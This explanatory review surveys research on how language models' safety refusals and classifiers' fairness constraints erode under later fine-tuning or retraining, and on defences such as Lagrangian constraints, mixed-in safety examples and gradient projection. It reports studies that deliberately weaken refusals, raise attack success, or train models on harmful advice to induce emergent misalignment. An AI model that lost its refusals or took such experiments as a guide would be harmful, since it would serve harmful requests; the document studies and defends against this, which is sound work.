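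Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last stage of the computation, which turns this recognition into a refusal. They found that in one module of the final layer, refusals became 11 times more sensitive to changes in the weights, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They also copied the final layer's activity from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97 per cent of the preference for refusing. This last test proves little, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer's output, so copying that output would restore almost any lost behaviour.

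Their measurements also complicate the theory of Springer and colleagues, which places refusals where the model is highly sensitive to change. Extra safety training made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive across most of the network. The drop may be partly due to the model's greater confidence, because the measure uses the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, and that gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain to refuse.

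### A wider survey of fine-tuning methods

A much larger study, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), found no general loss of safety. It fine-tuned four chatbots with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations and analysed 235 of the resulting models. All were trained with *parameter-efficient* methods, which train few parameters and leave the original weights frozen. LoRA and a related method, IA³, adjust the computation inside the network. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning instead learn extra input, which the model reads along with the user's message.

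The average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change, but the results varied widely by fine-tuning method and starting model. LoRA and IA³ each improved safety in six of the eleven categories of harm, while Prompt-Tuning reduced it in seven and P-Tuning in all eleven. Google's Gemma became less safe in every category, Llama hardly changed, and Qwen improved slightly. Mistral, whose developers had given it no specific safety training, became safer with some methods and less safe with others.

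Prompt-Tuning changes none of the model's own weights, so the losses under it are unlikely to come from damaged weights. The learned input may instead put the model in an unfamiliar situation where its refusals work less well. Learning rate, number of passes through the data and choice of conversation dataset made little difference to safety. But Taraghi and colleagues left out ten models that failed to run properly and nineteen that could no longer converse well, so their averages may understate the worst damage.

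Fairness declined more consistently than safety. The researchers measured fairness with BBQ, the test of stereotypes, which has questions about nine kinds of social group. Some questions leave out the details needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". One example describes a boy and a girl who stay behind after a mathematics lesson and asks who is bad at mathematics. Accuracy on such questions fell by at least 13 percentage points in the worst-affected quarter of the models. Across the whole test, the largest falls were on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. IA³ caused no significant decline, and Qwen was the most resilient of the four chatbots.

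Erosion could explain part of this decline. The questions test abstention as well as bias, and conversational training rewards fluent answers far more often than it rewards saying "I don't know." Safety and accuracy on the ambiguous questions also fell in 96 other models, which were trained on programming tasks. Matched comparisons showed no overall difference in safety between models trained on code and models trained on conversation.

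### When the new task is mathematical reasoning

Losing refusals might help a model when the new task is mathematics. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on three mathematics datasets and measured how often they gave harmful responses to harmful requests. The rate rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points after training on plain arithmetic, 1.0 after Math500 and 5.0 after GSM8K. Four models accounted for nearly all of the rise after GSM8K, and the other four changed by less than a point.

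Yan and colleagues conclude that harder problems do more damage. Their ordering of the datasets is odd, though, because Math500's competition problems are generally harder than GSM8K's grade-school ones. They have better evidence that the content of the worked solutions matters. When they rewrote solutions to remove shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation of a first guess, five of the eight models gave fewer harmful responses after training than before. Training on solutions with such shortcuts raised the rate of harmful responses in all eight. However, Mixtral-8x7B became 29 points more harmful even when the shortcuts were removed.

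A control experiment kept the text of the problems but trained the models to copy earlier information instead of reasoning. Harmful responses fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.3 points when the models were trained to reason. The control shows that reading mathematical text is harmless. However, copying is easy for a language model, and easy answers produce small gradients, so the difference may simply be due to copying changing the weights less.

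Yan and colleagues think that reasoning and refusal compete for the same neurons. When they switched off the neurons most active in refusals in the original models, harmful responses rose by 13 points and mathematical accuracy fell by 18 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered mathematical accuracy by 7 points. They also built a score that is high when these neurons become less active on harmful requests and more active on mathematics. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the correlation between this score and the increase in harmful responses was 0.89. In Phi-3.5-Mini, it was only 0.30.

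If mathematical ability and refusal compete, a model could become better at mathematics by giving up refusals. But two abilities can use the same neuron without competing for it. If switching off a neuron impairs both, that shows both depend on it, so training on mathematics would, if anything, tend to preserve it. Cho and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards mathematical ability, left refusals mostly intact. This counts against the idea that keeping refusals greatly reduces mathematical accuracy.

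Some of the rise in harmful responses after fine-tuning may come from longer reasoning rather than damaged refusals. Turning on Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, raised harmful responses from 15 to 23 per cent without changing the model's weights. Long reasoning often led the model to concentrate on carrying out the request and overlook the harm. Fine-tuning on worked solutions could have a similar effect by teaching a model to reason at length about everything.

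### Which examples speed the loss

Harmless examples also differ in how much damage they do. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows how small changes to the parameters accumulate in dangerous directions, and cites work that blames similarity between the new data and the data used in safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked instead at the size of each example's gradient. A large gradient usually means that the example answer is far from what the model would have written. They fine-tuned two chatbots on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in three ways, and measured attack success:

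| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification. A chatbot tends to answer these at length, while the answers in the dataset are a word or two long. Learning to be brief doesn't require a model to stop refusing, so this pattern fits drift better than erosion.

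Training on the examples with the largest gradients also moved the models back towards their state before they were trained as chatbots. In Qwen, the divergence from the original pretrained model was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on examples with moderate gradients. The divergence from the chatbot was 0.25 and 0.17, respectively. This supports Qi and colleagues' first explanation, that models forget their safety training. Bach and colleagues also found that the largest gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights slightly more than moderate gradients did in parts of the final layer, but not in the middle of the network.

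The damage might come from the examples or from larger updates. To separate the two, Bach and colleagues ran a longer experiment in which they trained models on four harmless tasks in succession (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension), with and without a cap on the size of the gradients. Averaged over the four stages, attack success in Qwen2.5-7B was 37 per cent with ordinary training and 31 per cent with the cap. They conclude that the examples matter more than the size of the updates, but the cap may hardly have reduced the updates, because they trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients.

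Using only examples with moderate gradients worked better, lowering average attack success to 10 per cent. Using those with the smallest gradients lowered it to 8 per cent, but the model then scored 0.8 points lower on the new tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same choice lowered attack success from 18 to 13 per cent and task performance by 1.9 points. Protecting refusals in this way therefore reduces task performance even if refusing harmful requests does not, because the examples that change the model least also teach it less.

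## Fairness after retraining

Retraining can make a fair classifier unfair if the developer drops the fairness constraint from the objective, if the new data differ from the old, or if the model's own decisions have changed the data. These causes are hard for an outsider to tell apart. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, after the lender has retrained the model or begun to serve applicants from other regions, the gap in approval rates exceeds the limit that would have blocked the launch. Overall accuracy, which the company tracks on its dashboard, has held steady.

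### Dropping the constraint

The constrained classifiers described earlier kept their constraints until training ended. In *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) removed the constraint and continued training. They first trained small networks on 60 per cent of Adult, a census dataset on incomes, with a penalty for treating men and women differently, at strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They then fine-tuned the networks on the rest of the data without the penalty.

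They tried two penalties, one for breaking demographic parity and one for breaking equalised odds. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the network predicts to be high earners. The equalised odds gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates plus the difference between their false positive rates.

| Penalty | Strength | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after | Error before | Error after |
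| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equalised odds | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.206 | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| Equalised odds | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.183 | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| Equalised odds | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.186 | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Demographic parity | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| Demographic parity | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.173 | 17.5% | 17.8% |
| Demographic parity | 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.172 | 20.2% | 17.1% |

A network trained with no penalty had gaps of 0.223 for equalised odds and 0.192 for demographic parity, so fine-tuning undid 69 to 89 per cent of the reduction the penalties had achieved. A stricter penalty gave almost no lasting protection. The three demographic-parity networks started with very different gaps, but all ended with a gap of about 0.17. The same happens in the worked example once the rule is gone.

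Erosion should also restore accuracy, with the largest gains where the penalty had reduced it most. At strength 0.9, the error fell by 1.4 and 3.1 points. But with the two milder demographic-parity penalties, the error rose slightly while the gap widened. Zhang and Zhou did not run a control in which gender carried no information about income, so their result is consistent with erosion but doesn't rule out drift.

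The retraining changed only the last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers compute. Those features must still have contained the information behind the fairness gap. Training with the fairness penalty had probably made the last layer cancel out that information, and a few updates to the layer were enough to undo this.

### Whether mitigation carries over to a new task

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Classifiers for hate speech often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they have learned to react to the name of the group. To prevent this in RoBERTa, a language model, Jin and colleagues measured how much a prediction changes when such a word is deleted, and penalised the square of the change. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned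 the whole network on a second dataset without the penalty.

The datasets were posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. The scores below come from tests on 77,000 template sentences. Each score adds up how far each group's false-alarm rate is from the overall rate, so a lower score is fairer.

| Final training data | No earlier stage | Earlier stage, no penalty | Earlier stage with penalty | Penalty in the final stage |
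| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gab, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both stages used posts from the same source, the benefit of the penalty clearly persisted. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from the earlier stage, with or without a penalty, and the penalty's contribution was within the margin of error. Results were more favourable on harmless sentences from the *New York Times*, where the Stormfront classifier got 81 per cent right after an earlier stage with the penalty and 77 per cent after one without it. In every row, though, a penalty in the final stage worked far better than one in the earlier stage.

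Some attempts at mitigation failed. In a task that links pronouns to people, a model that had an earlier training stage with mitigation was more biased than one with no earlier stage, though less biased than one whose earlier stage had no mitigation. A single model trained to reduce several biases at once gave unstable results.

To explain why the effect lasted, Jin and colleagues tracked how strongly the classifier reacted to group words, and the gradient of that reaction. Both were small after training with the penalty and stayed small throughout the later fine-tuning. They point out that the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel where the penalised training converges, so a small gradient suggests that the two objectives agree there. The price in the erosion formula would then be low. But the formula also contains ‖∇*g*‖², so a small gradient of the violation slows erosion even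 when the price is high.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that changing a model before fine-tuning had almost no effect on its bias afterwards. They changed RoBERTa by adding noise to its word representations, by skipping pre-training, or by subtracting the part of each representation that lay along a direction associated with gender. They then trained it to identify occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed. Subtracting the gender direction reduced the model's tendency to link pronouns with jobs. But after fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon's occupation correctly if the surgeon was male, regardless of how much they had subtracted.

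The fine-tuning data explained the classifier's bias much better than the original model's bias did. When the prevalence of women among an occupation's biographies was 10 per cent higher, the classifier's recognition rate for women relative to men was 6.5 per cent higher. A large reduction in the original model's bias, about as much as the subtraction achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that relative rate.

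These two findings conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to do a related task while ignoring the group words, whereas subtracting a direction from word representations does not teach a network to classify people without using gender. Steed and colleagues also regard their results as broadly consistent with the earlier ones.

Relearning the bias also makes the model more accurate on the biographies, since wording typical of women helps to predict that someone is a nurse. But balancing the numbers of men and women within each occupation barely changed the bias, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments on BERT, a similar model, with similar results. When they deleted the 75 words that BERT represented as closest to "he" and "she", the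 bias fell in every occupation, so proxies for gender in the text had apparently sustained it. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, deleting every mention of a group from the fine-tuning data helped only if the model had no pre-training. A pre-trained BERT already associated a word like "gay" with abuse, so bias from pre-training does matter where the fine-tuning data do not correct it.

Later work is just as divided. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's biases largely persist when developers adapt it by prompting alone, which leaves its weights unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in one task. *From Global to Local* (2025), which studies models that match images with text, argues that bias from pre-training is largely irrelevant after adaptation, because different models adapted to the same language model end up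 with the same representations. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) predicts that a debiased base model will remain essentially unbiased through later fine-tuning. But its test added the debiasing changes to models that had already been fine-tuned, so it did not measure whether those changes survive further training.

### A constraint that survives as lost information

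A constraint can still affect what a model is able to do after fine-tuning reverses it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied the common arrangement in which one company trains a base model and another fine-tunes it for a product. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, and treated the background, land or water, as the protected trait. They trained the base model to identify the bird under a fairness penalty, then retrained its last layer on new pictures under a second penalty that represented the product developer's own goals. They trained over 10,000 models, varying the type and strength of both penalties.

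A stronger penalty on the base model left the product developer with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The best accuracy available at a given fairness gap was lower. The type of penalty on the base model affected this trade-off more than the type the product developer chose, and using the same type for both did not consistently help.

In the worked example, suppose the base model's earlier layers compute *x* and a faint trace of the forbidden feature, 0.1*z*, and its last layer ignores the trace. A retrained last layer needs a weight of 5 on the trace to add 0.5*z* to its predictions. With the same step size as before, the first gradient step raises the influence of *z* by 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and reaching nine-tenths of the full 0.5 takes about 2,300 steps instead of 22. If the earlier layers compute only *x*, retraining the last layer can never restore the influence of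 *z*, and the loss stays at 0.125.

The theorem of Hopkins and colleagues has the same structure. They take the ratio of the fine-tuned model's dependence on the protected trait to the base model's. The larger this ratio, the larger the last layer's weights must be. A product developer who wants predictions to be independent of a second trait has to keep those weights small, so undoing the first constraint makes the second goal harder. Both limits on the weights also depend on the features and on the direction of the weights, so the theorem establishes a tension but not a fixed amount by which undoing the constraint hinders the second goal.

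Part of the accuracy loss in the experiment came from the choice of fairness measure. Water birds made up two-thirds of the pictures with water backgrounds and half of those with land backgrounds. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic-parity gap of 17 percentage points but no gap in false-positive rates. As expected, accuracy was easier to reconcile with equal false-positive rates than with demographic parity.

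The penalties evidently left most of the information about gender in the Adult networks. How much of such information a base model loses probably depends on how strict the penalty is and how deep in the network it acts. Retraining every layer could also let the network relearn the missing features from the raw pictures, but Hopkins and colleagues did not try this.

### New data and no constraint

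Fairness can also decline when nobody has removed anything from the objective. *Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector of artificially generated faces on 11 datasets in order of public release, each made with a different generation method. The training labels recorded only whether each face was real or fake. Das and colleagues used age, gender and skin tone labels on the test images to track four measures of fairness as training went on.

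A detector trained only on the newest fakes forgets the old ones, and its average accuracy on all the datasets so far fell to 46.6 per cent by the fifth dataset. Das and colleagues therefore tried six methods of *continual learning*, which aim to prevent forgetting. EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. DER++ and GradMatch keep some old examples and train on them again. SOYO, S-Prompts and PINA learn a separate prompt, a small set of added inputs, for each dataset and match every new image to one of them. For comparison, they also trained a detector on all the data so far. The table gives gaps between groups on the first dataset after training on all 11, where 0 means parity and 1 is the worst possible score.

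| Training method | Skin tone: accuracy | Skin tone: share of fakes caught | Gender: accuracy | Age: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First dataset only | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| All data kept | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Newest data only | 0.414 | 0.206 | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| EWC | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| DER++ | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| GradMatch | 0.231 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.221 |
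| SOYO | 0.547 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.137 |
| S-Prompts | 0.286 | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.166 |
| PINA | 0.531 | 0.103 | 0.017 | 0.110 |

SOYO was the most accurate of the six, at about 93 per cent, and had the smallest accuracy gap between men and women. It also had the largest accuracy gap between skin tones, larger even than that of the detector with no protection against forgetting, but it did better than the other five on demographic parity across skin tones. DER++ and GradMatch, at about 88 per cent, did better than SOYO on skin-tone accuracy and worse on age. The skin-tone scores are probably less reliable than the gender scores because they compare ten groups, some with few images.

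This detector had no fairness constraint that retraining could erode. Accuracy did not require it to become unfair either, since the detector trained on all the data stayed close to 99 per cent accurate, with gaps about as small as those at the start. The other detectors' losses came from drift.

Scarce data explains only part of the pattern. The replay methods did store fewer examples of rarer groups. But SOYO matched fewer than half of the images of the darkest-skinned people to the right prompt, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for the lightest-skinned, even though the darker group had more training data. EWC protected what the detector had learned about dark-skinned women, who made up about 12 per cent of the data, better than what it had learned about women of medium skin tone, who made up about 34 per cent. Das and colleagues suspect that the detectors forget features specific to particular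 groups. Overall forgetting did not reliably predict changes in fairness. On the third dataset, DER++ lost only about 6 points of accuracy but showed its largest increase in the age gap.

### When badly served users leave

In both kinds of retraining so far, the data came from outside. A deployed model can also influence who supplies its next training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a service such as speech recognition, whose users leave if it works badly for them. The developer retrains it on data from the users who remain. If group *k* has *n*ₖ users and suffers an average loss of *R*ₖ, its size in the next round is

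*n*ₖ*ν*(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ,

where *ν* is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b*ₖ is the number of new arrivals. Each model minimises the average loss over everyone who is left, so a smaller group counts for less.

Suppose the groups begin at the same size with the same loss, and that these sizes would persist if nothing disturbed them. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition under which this balance is unstable. Rearranged, it reads

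*ν*(*R*) + |*ν*′(*R*)|*ρ*/*K* > 1,

where *K* is the number of groups and *ν*′ measures how sharply users react to a higher loss. The number *ρ* measures how much a shift in the mix of users changes the groups' losses, and it is large when a model can serve one group better only by serving another worse. If the condition holds, any small imbalance grows.

In their simplest example, one group wants the prediction −1 and the other wants +1, the loss is the squared distance, and *ν*(*R*) = e^(−*R*). A prediction of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. Here *ρ* is 4, so the left-hand side is 0.37 + 0.37 × 4/2 = 1.10, and a small imbalance grows by about 10 per cent a round. Take 632 new arrivals per group in each round, which would keep two equal groups at 1,000 users each, and start with 1,050 and 950 instead:

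| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Prediction | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Price of predicting 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,050 | 950 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,158 | 888 | −0.13 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1,534 | 777 | −0.33 | 0.45 | 1.76 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 2,920 | 687 | −0.62 | 0.15 | 2.62 | 1.24 |

The last column gives the Lagrange multiplier for a norm that requires equal losses, and hence a prediction of 0, with violations measured by the prediction's distance from 0. When the groups are the same size, the multiplier is 0, because 0 is also the most accurate prediction on average. When they differ in size, enforcing the norm reduces accuracy, and the multiplier rises with every round of retraining. A developer who waits until round 30 to impose the norm will therefore lose much more accuracy than one who imposes it at the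 start.

With absolute instead of squared distance, the prediction jumps to the larger group, and no pattern of user loyalty can keep the groups balanced. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations disturbed this balance, and in most runs the accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, *distributionally robust optimisation*, gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses, without needing to know anyone's group. In the same simulation, it kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80 per cent. They also tested it on an autocomplete system by asking paid workers to retype tweets written in African American or standard American English and say whether they would keep using the system. Estimated retention for the African American English tweets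 rose from 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated the rounds of leaving and retraining from those answers, so the test does not show how real users behave over time. They advise against using the method for loans, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that the law protects.

### Training on a model's own text

A language model can change its own training data more directly, by writing it. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In some runs the model continued real biographies from their openings, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three examples. The fairness gap is based on squared differences in how often the model recognises the occupations of men and women. MMLU scores measure the model's general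 ability.

| Round | Completed biographies: gap | MMLU | New biographies: gap | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap grew in both runs while MMLU scores hardly changed. The later rounds support it less clearly. With completed biographies, the largest jump in the gap came after the MMLU score had already fallen by 7 points. With new biographies, the gap had almost returned to its starting value by the time the model scored no better than random guessing on MMLU.

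Proskurina and colleagues got better evidence from runs in which they restarted from the same earlier model in each round and changed only the synthetic data. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 with completed biographies and 18.9 with new ones, while MMLU scores had fallen by only 3 and 5 points, respectively. The researchers describe restarting as a partial remedy, but with new biographies it left a wider gap than continuous training did.

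Over the same rounds, the model became better at predicting its training text. That improvement could easily hide the problem, because each round measured it on synthetic text, which may have become more predictable. The improvement may also have been part of the cause. The model became steadily better at recognising female nurses relative to male nurses, and male professors relative to female professors. If its own biographies exaggerate such patterns, reproducing them lowers the loss in the next round, so training rewards the bias. The first stage, which used only human-written biographies, had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so synthetic text was not needed to start the increase.

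## Ways of keeping a constraint through further training

The networks that Zhang and Zhou retrained without a fairness penalty lost most of their fairness. A developer who regularly retrains a model therefore needs to preserve the constraint each time, and the obvious way is to keep a penalty in the training objective.

### A fixed penalty or an enforced limit

In the worked example, the outcome is *y* = *x* + 0.5*z* and the rule forbids any weight *b* on *z*. Suppose the developer adds ½*cb*² to the loss. The part of the loss that depends on *b* is then

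½(0.5 − *b*)² + ½*cb*²,

which is lowest at *b* = 0.5/(1 + *c*). The weight is 0.25 if *c* is 1, 0.05 if *c* is 9 and 0.005 if *c* is 99, but it never reaches 0, just as the squared penalties of Demir and colleagues could not hold differences between groups at zero.

A penalty of *cb* puts the weight on *z* at 0.5 − *c*. The weight is zero, as the constraint requires, only when *c* is exactly 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier. At *c* = 0.4 the weight is 0.1, and at *c* = 0.6 it is −0.1.

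Ramirez and colleagues object to such coefficients because developers rarely know the multiplier in advance, and because a nonconvex problem may have no right coefficient. They prove the second point with the problem described earlier, in which training minimises cos *u*, for *u* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *u* at or below ε. With a fixed coefficient, training minimises cos *u* + *c* sin *u* instead. This curve rises and then falls, so its lowest point is always at one end. It equals 1 at *u* = 0 and *c* at *u* = π/2. If *c* is below 1, training ends at π/2, where the violation is as large as possible. If *c* is above 1, training ends at 0, where there is no violation but the loss is at its worst. No value of *c* leads to the best permitted point, where sin *u* equals ε.

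The Lagrangian method described earlier adjusts the coefficient λ during training. Here, each round adds η(*b* − ε) to λ before the gradient step. The table shows the worked example with ε = 0 and both step sizes set to 0.1, starting from a model that obeys the rule.

| Round | Weight on *z* | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 36 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
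| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The model breaks the rule for about 35 rounds because λ starts at zero, as is usual, and grows only while the model is breaking the rule. A developer who is retraining the model can avoid this by starting λ at 0.5, the value it reached in the previous training. The weight then stays at 0 from the first round.

These plain updates don't converge on the sine and cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in λ, after which the method found the right answer at every limit they tested. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate limit for each example and reports a similar benefit from the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. Its best score for ranking search results was 0.743 with the augmented method and 0.711 with the plain one. With the smallest steps for λ, the plain method's score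 fell to 0.488, while the augmented method's stayed above 0.72.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared penalties and constraints on a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent for one class. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method came within a point for 15 of 20 step sizes from the same range. It reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest to the target. They accept that a finer search might find a good coefficient, but each attempt takes a full training run, while updating λ lengthened a single run by 2 to 5 per cent.

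For a norm that has to last through many retrainings, accountability may matter more than accuracy. Anyone can check a model against a stated limit and see that raising the limit relaxes the norm. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the norm, but colleagues may mistake it for ordinary tuning. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that should have no fairness gap. Its developer allows a small gap in exchange for accuracy, then reports only the accuracy. The norm can also weaken even if nobody changes the coefficient. If the effect of *z* in new data rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a squared penalty with *c* at 9 lets the weight on *z* rise from 0.05 to 0.08.

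Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections to constrained training. They grant that penalties suit preferences, fit existing software and often give acceptable results, but reply that an acceptable compromise is not compliance when a norm is non-negotiable. The other two objections are that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, partly because it estimates violations from small batches of data, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new cases. They reply that penalties have the same two weaknesses. That is a fair response to someone who prefers penalties, but the second weakness is serious in retraining. If the new data contain no cases to which the norm applies, the measured violation is zero, and λ can shrink while the norm weakens undetected.

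A fixed coefficient can work if the penalty applies only to violations, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. In the worked example, a penalty of *c* × max(*b*, 0) keeps the weight at exactly 0 for any *c* above 0.5. In the sine and cosine problem with ε at 0.1, a penalty of *c* × max(sin *u* − ε, 0) puts the minimum in the right place for any *c* above about 1.11. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of this form to limit a chatbot's average harm, and argues that a large enough coefficient makes multiplier updates unnecessary. But the coefficient has to exceed the rate at which accuracy improves as the norm is relaxed, and new data can raise that rate. If the effect of *z* rose to 0.8, a coefficient of 0.6 would let the weight settle at 0.2, while the Lagrangian method would raise λ to 0.8 and bring the weight back to 0.

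Multipliers also work in reinforcement learning. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds them to GRPO by giving each constraint its own multiplier and combining the constraint signals with the reward. It rescales the weights so that one badly violated constraint can dominate an update without making training unstable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does not change the model's parameters. It estimates λ from a small calibration set and uses it to penalize harm when choosing among the model's answers. After each retraining, a developer would only need to re-estimate λ. But the method fails on a request if the model no longer produces any harmless answers to it.

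### Mixing in examples of the norm

Developers of language models often just add examples of the desired behaviour to the new training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Generalization* that models can overfit to those examples. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could correct when asked directly. This was drift, because a model that checked every answer would have fitted the data equally well.

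To stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers, researchers added examples in which the assistant rejected false claims about capital cities. The protection depended on the subject, so on questions about divisors, only examples about divisors worked.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies to try to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Mixing these examples into the training data made the model's behaviour on other subjects slightly worse. Giving the examples more weight improved that behaviour but lowered performance on the medical task. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original answers on the same examples gave a better compromise between the two goals.

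A toy task shows the overfitting more clearly. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour for each combination of a word and a position, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. The model forgot the original rule for every other kind of word. When they added one word from another category to the new data, the model learned the right colours for that word but usually not for others in its category. Adding five words from a category improved its answers for the rest of that category and sometimes for other categories.

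Choosing better examples can help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, also trained models on narrow sets of bad answers, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They ranked candidate examples by how much better an aligned model predicted them than deliberately misaligned models did, then discarded refusals, which had made the model's ordinary answers incoherent. Examples chosen this way worked best overall among the methods they compared, while random ones had only a modest effect.

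Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty kept the model from learning an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour, which seems to conflict with the good results of Azarbal and colleagues. The results probably differ because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the new task's own examples, where the model needs to change, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate examples of good behaviour.

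Mixing also fails when the new data conflict more strongly with the norm. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews and made a share of the 1,000 training examples openly harmful. The defences could use 100 safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 1,000 harmful requests.

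| Share of harmful training data | No defence | Mixing | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

### Projecting the update away from the norm

The projection in the last column changes the update itself. Let **g** be the gradient of the loss on the new task and **s** the gradient of the loss on the safety examples. If **g** · **s** is negative, the two conflict, and Yi and colleagues replace **g** with

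**g** − (**g** · **s** / ‖**s**‖²)**s**.

The projected gradient is perpendicular to **s**, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. At the constrained optimum of the worked example, the whole gradient lies along **s**, so projection removes all of it and the weights don't change. If new data also raised the effect of *x* from 1 to 1.2, the model could learn that change while the weight on *z* stayed at 0.

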